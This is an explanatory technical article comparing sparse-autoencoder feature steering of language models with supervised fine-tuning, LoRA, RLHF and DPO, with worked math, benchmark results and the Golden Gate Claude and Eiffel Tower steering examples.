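# Sparse-autoencoder steering compared with fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO for controlling language models

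## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

Sparse-autoencoder steering changes what a large language model writes by adjusting a few of the numbers the model computes as it runs. Developers usually get such changes (a warmer tone, shorter answers, a refusal to help with a crime) by training the model further, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Advocates of steering claim that it can make many of the same changes with far less effort. Prompting, which means asking the model in words, is the baseline for all of these methods because it takes almost no effort.

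### Weights and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Each calculation passes through a stack of layers, and what a layer does depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and every question.

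An activation is an intermediate result of the model's calculation, a vector (list of numbers) that the model computes for one token at one layer. The model computes its activations anew on every run, and they depend on the text, so the word "bank" gets a different activation in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running activation that passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads this activation and adds its own output to it. Researchers call it the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab's course on transformer structure credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). This matters for steering because a vector added to the residual stream halfway up the stack changes what every later layer reads, and can therefore change the words the model produces.

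A developer can change a model's weights or its activations. Training changes the weights once, and every later run uses the new weights. To undo the change, the developer has to restore a saved copy or train again. Steering leaves the weights alone and edits the activations on every run until the developer switches the edit off. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning as reshaping the landscape that the computation crosses, prompting as moving the starting point, and steering as deflecting the path.

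### The methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, which has its own direction and a level that varies from token to token. Many features match something a person can name. SAE steering means raising, lowering or fixing the level of one or more features while the model runs.

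The best-known example of steering is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic made available for 24 hours in May 2024. Researchers had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had neither added a hidden instruction to the prompt nor fine-tuned the model on new data, and described the edit as precise and surgical. The edit was precise in which feature it changed, but its effect on conversation was less precise, because the model also mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

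Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely, token by token. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. Developers can also use LoRA for preference training, but in comparisons with steering, the term usually means supervised fine-tuning with this method.

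RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its responses, and their choices are used to train a reward model that scores text. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that SFT optimises the prediction of the next token, while RLHF optimises the whole response and also teaches the model what to avoid. He considers RLHF to need far more compute, data and time than simple instruction fine-tuning.

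Lambert also gives an example of how much training of this kind can change. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw Llama 3.1 405B model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and other similar training, answers in two sentences and stops. The example does not isolate RLHF's contribution, but it gives an idea of how large a change steering would have to produce to replace training altogether.

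Like RLHF, DPO needs preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. It trains the language model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning of the training settings.

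Prompting changes only the model's input. The developer puts an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, before the user's question, and does not need to train the model or look inside it. Ostermann and colleagues note that results can change with the phrasing and the order of the examples, and that the instruction takes up part of the limited text a model can read at once.

### The case for steering

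In November 2024, Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, made the commercial case for feature steering in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He first argues that fine-tuning takes skill, time and money, because someone has to curate a dataset, train the model, check the result and repeat. He adds that the model often picks up spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that the developer never intended to teach. If all the polite examples happen to be long, for instance, the model may learn to ramble as well as to be polite. Finding the fault in the dataset afterwards is hard. Ho reported that Goodfire's customers were already moving away from fine-tuning for such reasons, towards prompts they could revise quickly and newer models they could switch to.

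He argued that steering gives developers both quick revision and deep control. In his view, changing a feature is as easy as testing a new prompt, and the result is in effect "zero data, no-code fine-tuning". He added that developers can adjust a feature's strength by degrees, whereas they can only reword a prompt. For example, a developer with ten groups of customers could keep one prompt and adjust a conciseness feature for each group, doing in minutes what might have taken months of fine-tuning.

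Ho's post was promoting the method, and it closes with a link to Goodfire's platform. Its evidence is a chart of response length at different steering strengths and a sample conversation, with no test against a fine-tuned model. Ho limited the claim considerably by conceding that a developer who wants to put new knowledge into a model should fine-tune it, because steering can only draw on what the model already has. He also expected developers to keep writing careful prompts and to steer where the prompts fell short.

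Other material from Goodfire qualifies the slogan. In December 2024, when it launched Ember, a service that let customers steer Llama 3.3 70B, the company acknowledged that finding the right features at the right strength was a challenge in a model of that size, and it offered a tool to search for them. So changing a feature may well be as easy as testing a prompt, once somebody has found the feature. McGrath (2024), Goodfire's chief scientist, had already reported in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* that intervening on some features had reliable effects, while intervening on others that looked very similar had little or no effect.

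"Zero data" also needs qualifying, because it applies to the customer but not to whoever builds the SAE. Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama-3-8B on activations from a large collection of chat conversations, and McGrath reported that features from SAEs trained on other kinds of text transferred less well to chat.

Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo and API in February 2026, according to a notice now at the top of Ho's post. The notice gives no reason, so the deprecation doesn't prove that steering failed. But Goodfire no longer recommends the product behind the most quotable version of the claim, and support for the claim has to come from other people's evidence.

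### What would have to be true

Ho's argument bundles together several claims that could come apart. A method might be quick to revise and still too weak to be worth revising, or strong and quick but harmful to the rest of the model's behaviour. Separating them gives four questions to put to every method:

- How well does it produce the behaviour the developer wants, on new inputs as well as on the ones used to set it up, and does it do better than a good prompt?
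- What does it cost to set up, and what must the developer redo when the wanted behaviour changes?
- How much does it depend on data, how good must the data be, and who has to supply them?
- What else changes in the model, including any loss of general ability?

Ostermann and colleagues use eight narrower criteria: reliability, generalisation, specificity, compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability (whether several changes can work together), usability and reversibility. Most of these fit under one of the four questions. For example, reversibility is part of how much effort revision takes, and specificity is the absence of side effects.

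Ostermann and colleagues rate steering favourably in general but disagree with Goodfire about steering with learned dictionaries, the family to which SAEs belong. They list compute and data demands as a known drawback of this method, but rate simpler steering vectors, which come from subtracting one set of activations from another, well on both counts. The difference presumably reflects the work of training the dictionary, since Ostermann and colleagues seem to have counted everyone's effort, while Ho counted only the customer's. Their ratings summarise earlier work rather than new experiments, and they call them indicative rather than definitive.

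### Why the evidence comes in pieces

The obvious experiment would test SAE steering, SFT, RLHF, DPO and a good prompt on the same model and behaviour, and judge all the results in the same way. Few studies come close to doing this. Researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompts, and Ostermann and colleagues found only limited comparison with fine-tuning.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, one of the broadest recent comparisons, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The methods include SAE steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full SFT, but neither RLHF nor DPO as a baseline. The SFT comparison is also limited, because they ran SFT on only 20 concepts to save compute, while the other methods had a set of 500 to draw on.

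A smaller study, *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025), compares an SAE-refined steering vector with seven baselines, including supervised fine-tuning with LoRA but not preference training. Its prompting baseline is the stock instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which measures how the model behaves unsteered, not how well a prompt written to steer it would work.

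Studies of training have the opposite gap. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) is unusual in including SFT, RLHF and DPO among its training runs, but it ran DPO on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on a different model, so any difference between their results could come from the method or the model.

Part of the explanation is probably practical. Anyone can pay to run DPO on a closed model through its maker's API, as that study did, without access to the model's activations. SAE steering requires that access and an SAE trained for that exact model, so researchers repeatedly use the few open models with ready-made SAEs, especially Gemma 2. Most of the steering results come from models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well they apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

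Much of the comparison therefore has to be pieced together from separate studies, which makes it less reliable. If steering beats method A in one study and method A beats method B in another, steering might not beat method B in a direct test, because the studies differ in their models, behaviours and judges.

Researchers also disagree about results within a single benchmark. AxBench measures how well a method makes a model bring a chosen concept into its answers, and in early tests SAE steering did much worse than rival methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labels features using labelled datasets instead of the usual descriptions written by a language model. It reports that SAEs then steer substantially better than the early tests suggested, though still not as well as prompts. Some of the apparent weakness of SAE steering may therefore come from how people choose the features.

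## How does steering with a sparse autoencoder work?

To steer a model with an SAE, a developer must first train an SAE or download an existing one. The developer then searches its dictionary for a feature that seems to match the wanted behaviour, decides how strongly to adjust it, edits the activations while the model generates text, and checks the output. Choosing the feature and the strength is harder than the edit itself, which is simple arithmetic.

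### Learning the dictionary

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature levels, and a decoder, which turns the levels back into an activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude, compute the level of feature i for an activation x as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned offset. If the sum comes out negative, the level is zero and the feature is inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

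x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total of the feature levels and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features, few of which would be likely to match anything a person could name. The penalty multiplies each level by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the levels and lengthening all the directions to match. Some later SAEs use a different penalty. In Gemma Scope, a free collection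 of SAEs for Gemma 2, it depends on the number of active features rather than their total level.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

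A dictionary usually has far more features than an activation has numbers. For example, Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and researchers often use SAEs with 16,384 features on them. They use large dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. The directions can't all be exactly perpendicular when they outnumber the dimensions, so some features overlap.

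### How features get their labels

Training produces directions without names, so another language model usually names each feature from text on which the feature fires. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. The labelling model receives 15 passages of 21 tokens each, mostly the ones on which the feature fires most strongly, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. It then receives 14 unmarked passages and has to pick out the ones on which the feature fires, using only the description.

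A feature's interpretability score is the share of the 14 passages that the labelling model classifies correctly. Ten of the passages are random, so a model that always answered "none" would still score about 71% if the feature was inactive in all ten.

The descriptions vary widely in how useful they would be to a developer. Wang and colleagues' examples include "terms related to gravitational lensing and its effects in cosmology", but also "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which could cover almost anything.

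Labels can be very accurate for features that are easy to interpret. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's label. Strong activations matched closely, but weak ones matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other landmarks. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how accurate a typical label is.

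Even an accurate label describes only when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder weights wᵢ. Steering adds the direction dᵢ, and its effect depends on how the later layers process it. The autoencoder's training loss does not measure the text the model goes on to write. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts in which it fires. It also pointed out that a label names a topic but does not show whether turning up the feature will produce more or less of it. Turning up a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias increased the model's measured gender bias.

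### Which features steer?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose a way to tell input features from output features before steering. An input feature mainly tracks the text the model reads, while steering with an output feature has a recognisable effect on the text the model writes. To measure how well a feature fits each description, they first list the 20 tokens that its direction favours most. They get this list from the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where activations are converted into scores for the next token, and applies it directly to a vector from an earlier layer.

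The input score is the fraction of the feature's strongest-firing tokens that appear on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and push the feature hard. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's candidates for the next token, and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. A score near 1 means that the model is almost certain to write one of the feature's favoured tokens next. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on a single graphics processor and needs no examples of the concept.

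Two features from Gemma 2 show the difference between a high input score and a high output score. One, in layer 8, activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at a low strength did not visibly change how the model continued "She saw a". At a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. At a well-chosen strength, the model continued the same sentence by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, the model wrote "hair" repeatedly.

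Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features dominated the first half of each model and output features the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both measures. Few features scored high on both, and steering with those often produced a word that commonly appears with the intended one. For example, steering with a "contact" feature produced sentences full of "lenses".

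The low scores in the middle layers are a little puzzling, because the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. This may be because the output score is based on a single next token, so it could be low even for features that shape a response over several sentences.

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features scoring at least 0.9, the average number of favoured tokens in a short continuation rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, this test is partly circular because the same list of 20 tokens defines both the output score and success.

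AxBench provides a more independent check. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

AxBench originally reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE steering at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues removed features with an output score below 0.1 and obtained 0.546 and 0.470, and they base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But when they reran the test without the filter, they obtained 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different test instructions or an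 unstable judge might explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's.

The filtered average also covers fewer concepts, because AxBench assigns a particular feature to each concept and removing the feature removes its concept. A developer who wanted one of the removed concepts would benefit from learning early that its feature is a poor choice, but would still have to find another feature.

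Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, on three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They compared interpretability and steering performance using Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The result was 0.298, which means the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

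The link was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and it disappeared among those with 500 or more. Denser SAEs may still work for steering, however, because *Steering LLMs?* found usable features in both sparse and dense SAEs from Gemma Scope.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model's confidence. They steered with each feature and kept those that most raised or lowered the probability of the model's top next token. This increased the average steering score on AxBench's scale from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting features by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same models.

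The paper reports an average advantage of 52.52% over the output score, but these averages imply only 13% to 41%, depending on the model. The reported figure may be an average of the percentages for individual SAEs, which would give a different result. The paper also tested several selection sizes and kept the best for each SAE, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

They found only a weak link between interpretability and steering across all 90 SAEs, which is enough to make a feature's label a poor substitute for steering with the feature and reading what the model writes. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that interpretability stops mattering once one selects the best features. The τ of −0.069 they give compares an SAE's interpretability with its percentage gain from selection, not with how well it steers afterwards. An SAE that steers badly to begin with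 has more room for a large percentage gain, so a τ near zero is compatible with interpretability still helping somewhat.

### Making the edit

The edit takes place at the layer on which the SAE was trained. For each token, the program runs the encoder and decoder and records the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. It sets the level of the chosen feature, k, to a new value α and leaves the other levels alone. It then runs the decoder again and adds e back. Only one term in the decoder's sum has changed, so the edited activation is

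x′ = x + (α − fₖ(x))dₖ

The program adds the error back because the SAE's copy is imperfect. If the program passed on only the copy, the model would lose, on every token, whatever the SAE failed to capture, even if nobody changed a level.

Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers. A dictionary has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and its constant vector is zero. For the activation (2, 1.1), the encoder gives A a level of 2, B a level of 1 and C a level of 0. The decoder rebuilds the activation as (2, 1), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1).

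When C is fixed at 5, the decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to its copy and gets (5, 5). Adding the error back gives an edited activation of (5, 5.1).

The edit changed only the level of C, but it also increased the activation's length from about 2.3 to 7.1, so most of the vector now comes from the edit. Transformers typically rescale activations to a standard length before a layer processes them, so the original (2, 1.1) now has about a third of its former weight. Strong steering can therefore drown out the user's question, the grammar of the sentence and everything else the activation carried.

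The component along A also rose, from 2 to 5, because C points partly in the same direction. A later layer that responds to A will therefore react much as if we had increased A directly. Features in a real model usually overlap much less than in this example, but each can overlap with thousands of others, and stronger steering increases the effect of every overlap.

People use "steering" both for fixing a feature's activation at a set level and for adding a set multiple of its direction, but the two can give different results. If feature C is inactive, fixing it at 5 and adding 5 times its direction have the same effect. If C is already at 4, fixing it at 5 raises it by 1, while the addition takes it to 9. If C is at 7, fixing it at 5 lowers it. Fixing therefore keeps the feature at the same level on every token, while adding leaves it higher on tokens where the text already activates it.

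Published studies use both kinds of edit and measure strength in different units, so a strength of 10 may be mild in one study and extreme in another.

| Work | Edit | Unit of strength | Strengths used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Fixes the level | The feature's own maximum level | −5 to 10 in the examples |
| *Steering LLMs?* | Fixes the level | The level itself | 100 to 575 |
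| Anthropic, October 2024 | Adds along the direction | A "steering factor" | −20 to 20 |
| Arad and colleagues | Adds to the level | The level of the most active feature on the prompt | 0.2 to 20, and up to 100 on AxBench |
| Wang and colleagues | Adds along the direction | A scale for each feature, such as its maximum level | Six values per feature |

Arad and colleagues' edit also differs in that it decodes the changed feature levels without adding back the reconstruction error. Their scores therefore reflect both the feature's effect and any damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

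### From Golden Gate Claude to the Eiffel Tower

Golden Gate Claude came from an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their largest dictionary that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though they trained the SAE only on text. To test whether the feature influenced behaviour, they fixed its activation at ten times its maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

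When a feature for errors in computer code was fixed at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no errors. At minus five times that maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and produced the answer that the correct program would have given. These examples were chosen to show that the labels described what the features did, and the paper did not measure how often such edits work.

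Later the same week, Anthropic opened the steered model to the public, with a notice warning users not to expect reasonable responses. Willison (2024) posted one of the model's recipes on his blog. Its steps include gently wiping away any fog, pouring warm chocolate over the bridge and letting it air-dry so that pedestrians can still walk along it. The demo was a strong demonstration that a feature can control behaviour, but a developer building a product would need the answers to stay reasonable.

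Outside researchers later tried to reproduce the effect on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. They found a suitable feature in layer 15 of 32, with a highest recorded level of 4.77. Almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish, although roughly 25 to 50 should have worked based on the multiples of the highest level that Anthropic had used.

The range of strengths that worked was narrow, and it depended on the question. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and broke down into repetition at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and worked the Eiffel Tower into its answer well at 11, so no single strength suited both questions.

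To look for the best compromise, the researchers tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and had a judge model score the answers on AxBench's three scales. Below a threshold, the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. Above it, mentions became more common, but fluency and relevance fell quickly. At still higher strengths, the mentions stopped and the model wrote strings of the letter E. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's highest recorded level.

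This may help explain why Anthropic could push so much harder. At layer 15 of the Llama model, a typical activation has a length of about 15. Ten times the feature's maximum would be 48, more than three times the activation's whole length, so it would overwhelm the original as the edit in the worked example did. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with the length of Claude's activations, ten times that maximum could still have been a moderate push. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to check this, and Claude's larger size or a luckier choice of feature might also be responsible.

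Even at its best setting, the steered model did much worse than a model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. On 400 further prompts, the steered model averaged 0.44 out of 2 on the combined score, and the prompted model averaged 1.67. Fluency suffered most, at 0.78 against 1.55. The test covered only one concept in one small model, and the judge's scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

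The researchers then tried fixing the feature's level instead of adding its direction. The model mentioned the tower more often, with no loss of fluency. AxBench had found that adding the direction worked better on Gemma models, so the better choice may depend on the model or the concept. The researchers also reduced the repetition by making the model's word choice less random and penalising words it had already used. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once, across four layers, hardly helped. The researchers suspected that the features largely duplicated one another, but could not rule out that their search had missed the best combination of strengths.

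## How do supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO work?

A developer who steers a model chooses a feature and a strength, while one who trains it supplies data and a loss, which is a number that falls as the model's outputs get closer to the wanted ones. An optimiser then works out which small change to each trainable weight would lower the loss, makes all of those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of data. SFT, RLHF and DPO can all use the same optimiser, but they differ in their data and their loss.

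### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

SFT uses prompts paired with example responses. If q is a prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of its example response, the loss is

−Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading the prompt and the response so far. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers use the same loss to train a model on raw text in the first place, so SFT changes the data but not the objective.

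InstructGPT, for example, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors provided the SFT data by writing example responses to some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained the model on this data for 16 passes. The model was overfitting after the first pass, judging by its loss on held-out examples, but people's ratings of its responses kept improving with further passes. The next-token loss is therefore only a rough guide to what people want from a response, which is one reason to train on their preferences as well.

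Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA changes far fewer, as Hu, Shen and colleagues showed in *LoRA* (2021). A layer multiplies its input x by large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix, W₀, and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the output becomes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. Together, A and B contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

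The low rank restricts which changes the optimiser can make, but Hu and colleagues found that LoRA still matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their tests. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF needs a score for whole responses, but in early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how they instead asked people to pick the best of four responses. They used 5,000 of these choices to train a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and Wu, 2020) then reported that people preferred summaries from models trained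 with RLHF to both human-written summaries and those from much larger models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

InstructGPT applied the method to many kinds of instructions. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 preference pairs. Two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy.

To turn the pairs into scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response y to a prompt q has a reward r(q, y), and that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability

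σ(r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final step, which produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss on a preference pair is

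−log σ(r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l))

which is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other. Once trained, it can score any number of new responses without further human effort.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty

The next stage trains the language model to write responses with high rewards. Let π(y|q) be the probability that the model responds to q with y, and π_ref(y|q) the same probability for the reference model, normally the SFT model. RLHF maximises the average of

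r(q, y) − β log[π(y|q) / π_ref(y|q)]

over many prompts and over responses that the model itself writes. The logarithm is the response's log-ratio. It is zero if training has left the response's probability unchanged, positive if the response has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log-ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. It is never negative.

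The model picks tokens one at a time and the score arrives only when the response is complete, so the optimiser cannot simply trace the reward back through the model. Most early RLHF work instead used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts each score. PPO makes a response's tokens more likely if it scores above the prediction and less likely if it scores below. PPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pipeline brittle because it has to coordinate four models: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

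The coefficient β controls how strongly the model is penalized for departing from the reference model. If a response becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, its log-ratio is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.23. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than that.

A low β lets training move the model further from the reference model to increase reward, but this can make its responses worse. The reward model was trained on responses much like the reference model's, so its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away. Ziegler and colleagues found that allowing a greater distance produced higher rewards but less natural text. They also found that training runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. Like steering strength,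 β affects how much the model changes, but changing β generally requires retraining.

### From RLHF to DPO

DPO starts from the same objective. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* begins by asking what the ideal model would look like if the rewards were known. The answer is

π*(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) × exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q)

The ideal model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by the normalising term Z(q). This term is the sum of those products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

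To see why this model is the best possible, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(q, y) = β log[π*(y|q) / π_ref(y|q)] + β log Z(q)

Substituting this into the RLHF objective cancels the reference model and leaves

β log Z(q) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

KL(π ‖ π*) measures how far the trained model π is from the ideal model π*. Training cannot affect Z(q), which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*, which makes the KL term zero.

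In this formula, a smaller β makes the ideal model favor higher-reward responses more strongly. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The ideal model then chooses the better response about 52% of the time with β = 10, 73% with β = 1, and over 99.99% with β = 0.1.

A developer cannot use the formula directly because Z(q) is a sum over all possible responses. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

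But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(q) appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them:

r(q, y_w) − r(q, y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|q) / π_ref(y_w|q)] − β log[π*(y_l|q) / π_ref(y_l|q)]

The last step is to put the model in training, π, in place of π* and to insert this difference into the reward model's loss. The result is the DPO loss for one preference pair:

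−log σ(β log[π(y_w|q) / π_ref(y_w|q)] − β log[π(y_l|q) / π_ref(y_l|q)])

Computing the DPO loss takes only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to responses already in the dataset. Training therefore doesn't require the model to generate text, and it uses no separate reward model or critic. A response's reward is instead β times its log-ratio, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Researchers have since proposed many variants of this loss, including SimPO, which drops the reference model.

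### A worked pair

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

Suppose that after training with β = 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +0.5 and the rejected one −1.5. The chosen response is now about 1.65 times as likely as before, and the rejected one has about 22% of its original probability. The margin is 0.1 × (0.5 − (−1.5)) = 0.2, and the loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.598.

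Now suppose that the log-ratios are −1 and −3 instead. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 − (−3)) = 0.2 again, so the loss is also about 0.598. But both responses have become less likely, with the chosen one at about 37% of its original probability and the rejected one at about 5%. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so it can be the same for a model that has become more likely to write the chosen response and one that has become less likely to write either. The lost probability must have gone to other responses, which nobody compared and which may be worse.

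The loss also gives the most influence to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.45 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.05 for a margin of 3. When *Direct Preference Optimization* tested a simpler method without this weighting, the model's text degenerated.

### What the optimiser does that steering cannot

In all three methods, the developer specifies the desired outputs and the optimiser finds changes to the model's weights that produce them. The developer doesn't have to identify the part of the model responsible for a behaviour such as politeness, or choose among thousands of SAE features with unreliable labels. However, these methods don't provide a description of what changed inside the model. An SAE feature has a label that the developer can check against the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning produces only slightly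 different values for millions or billions of weights.

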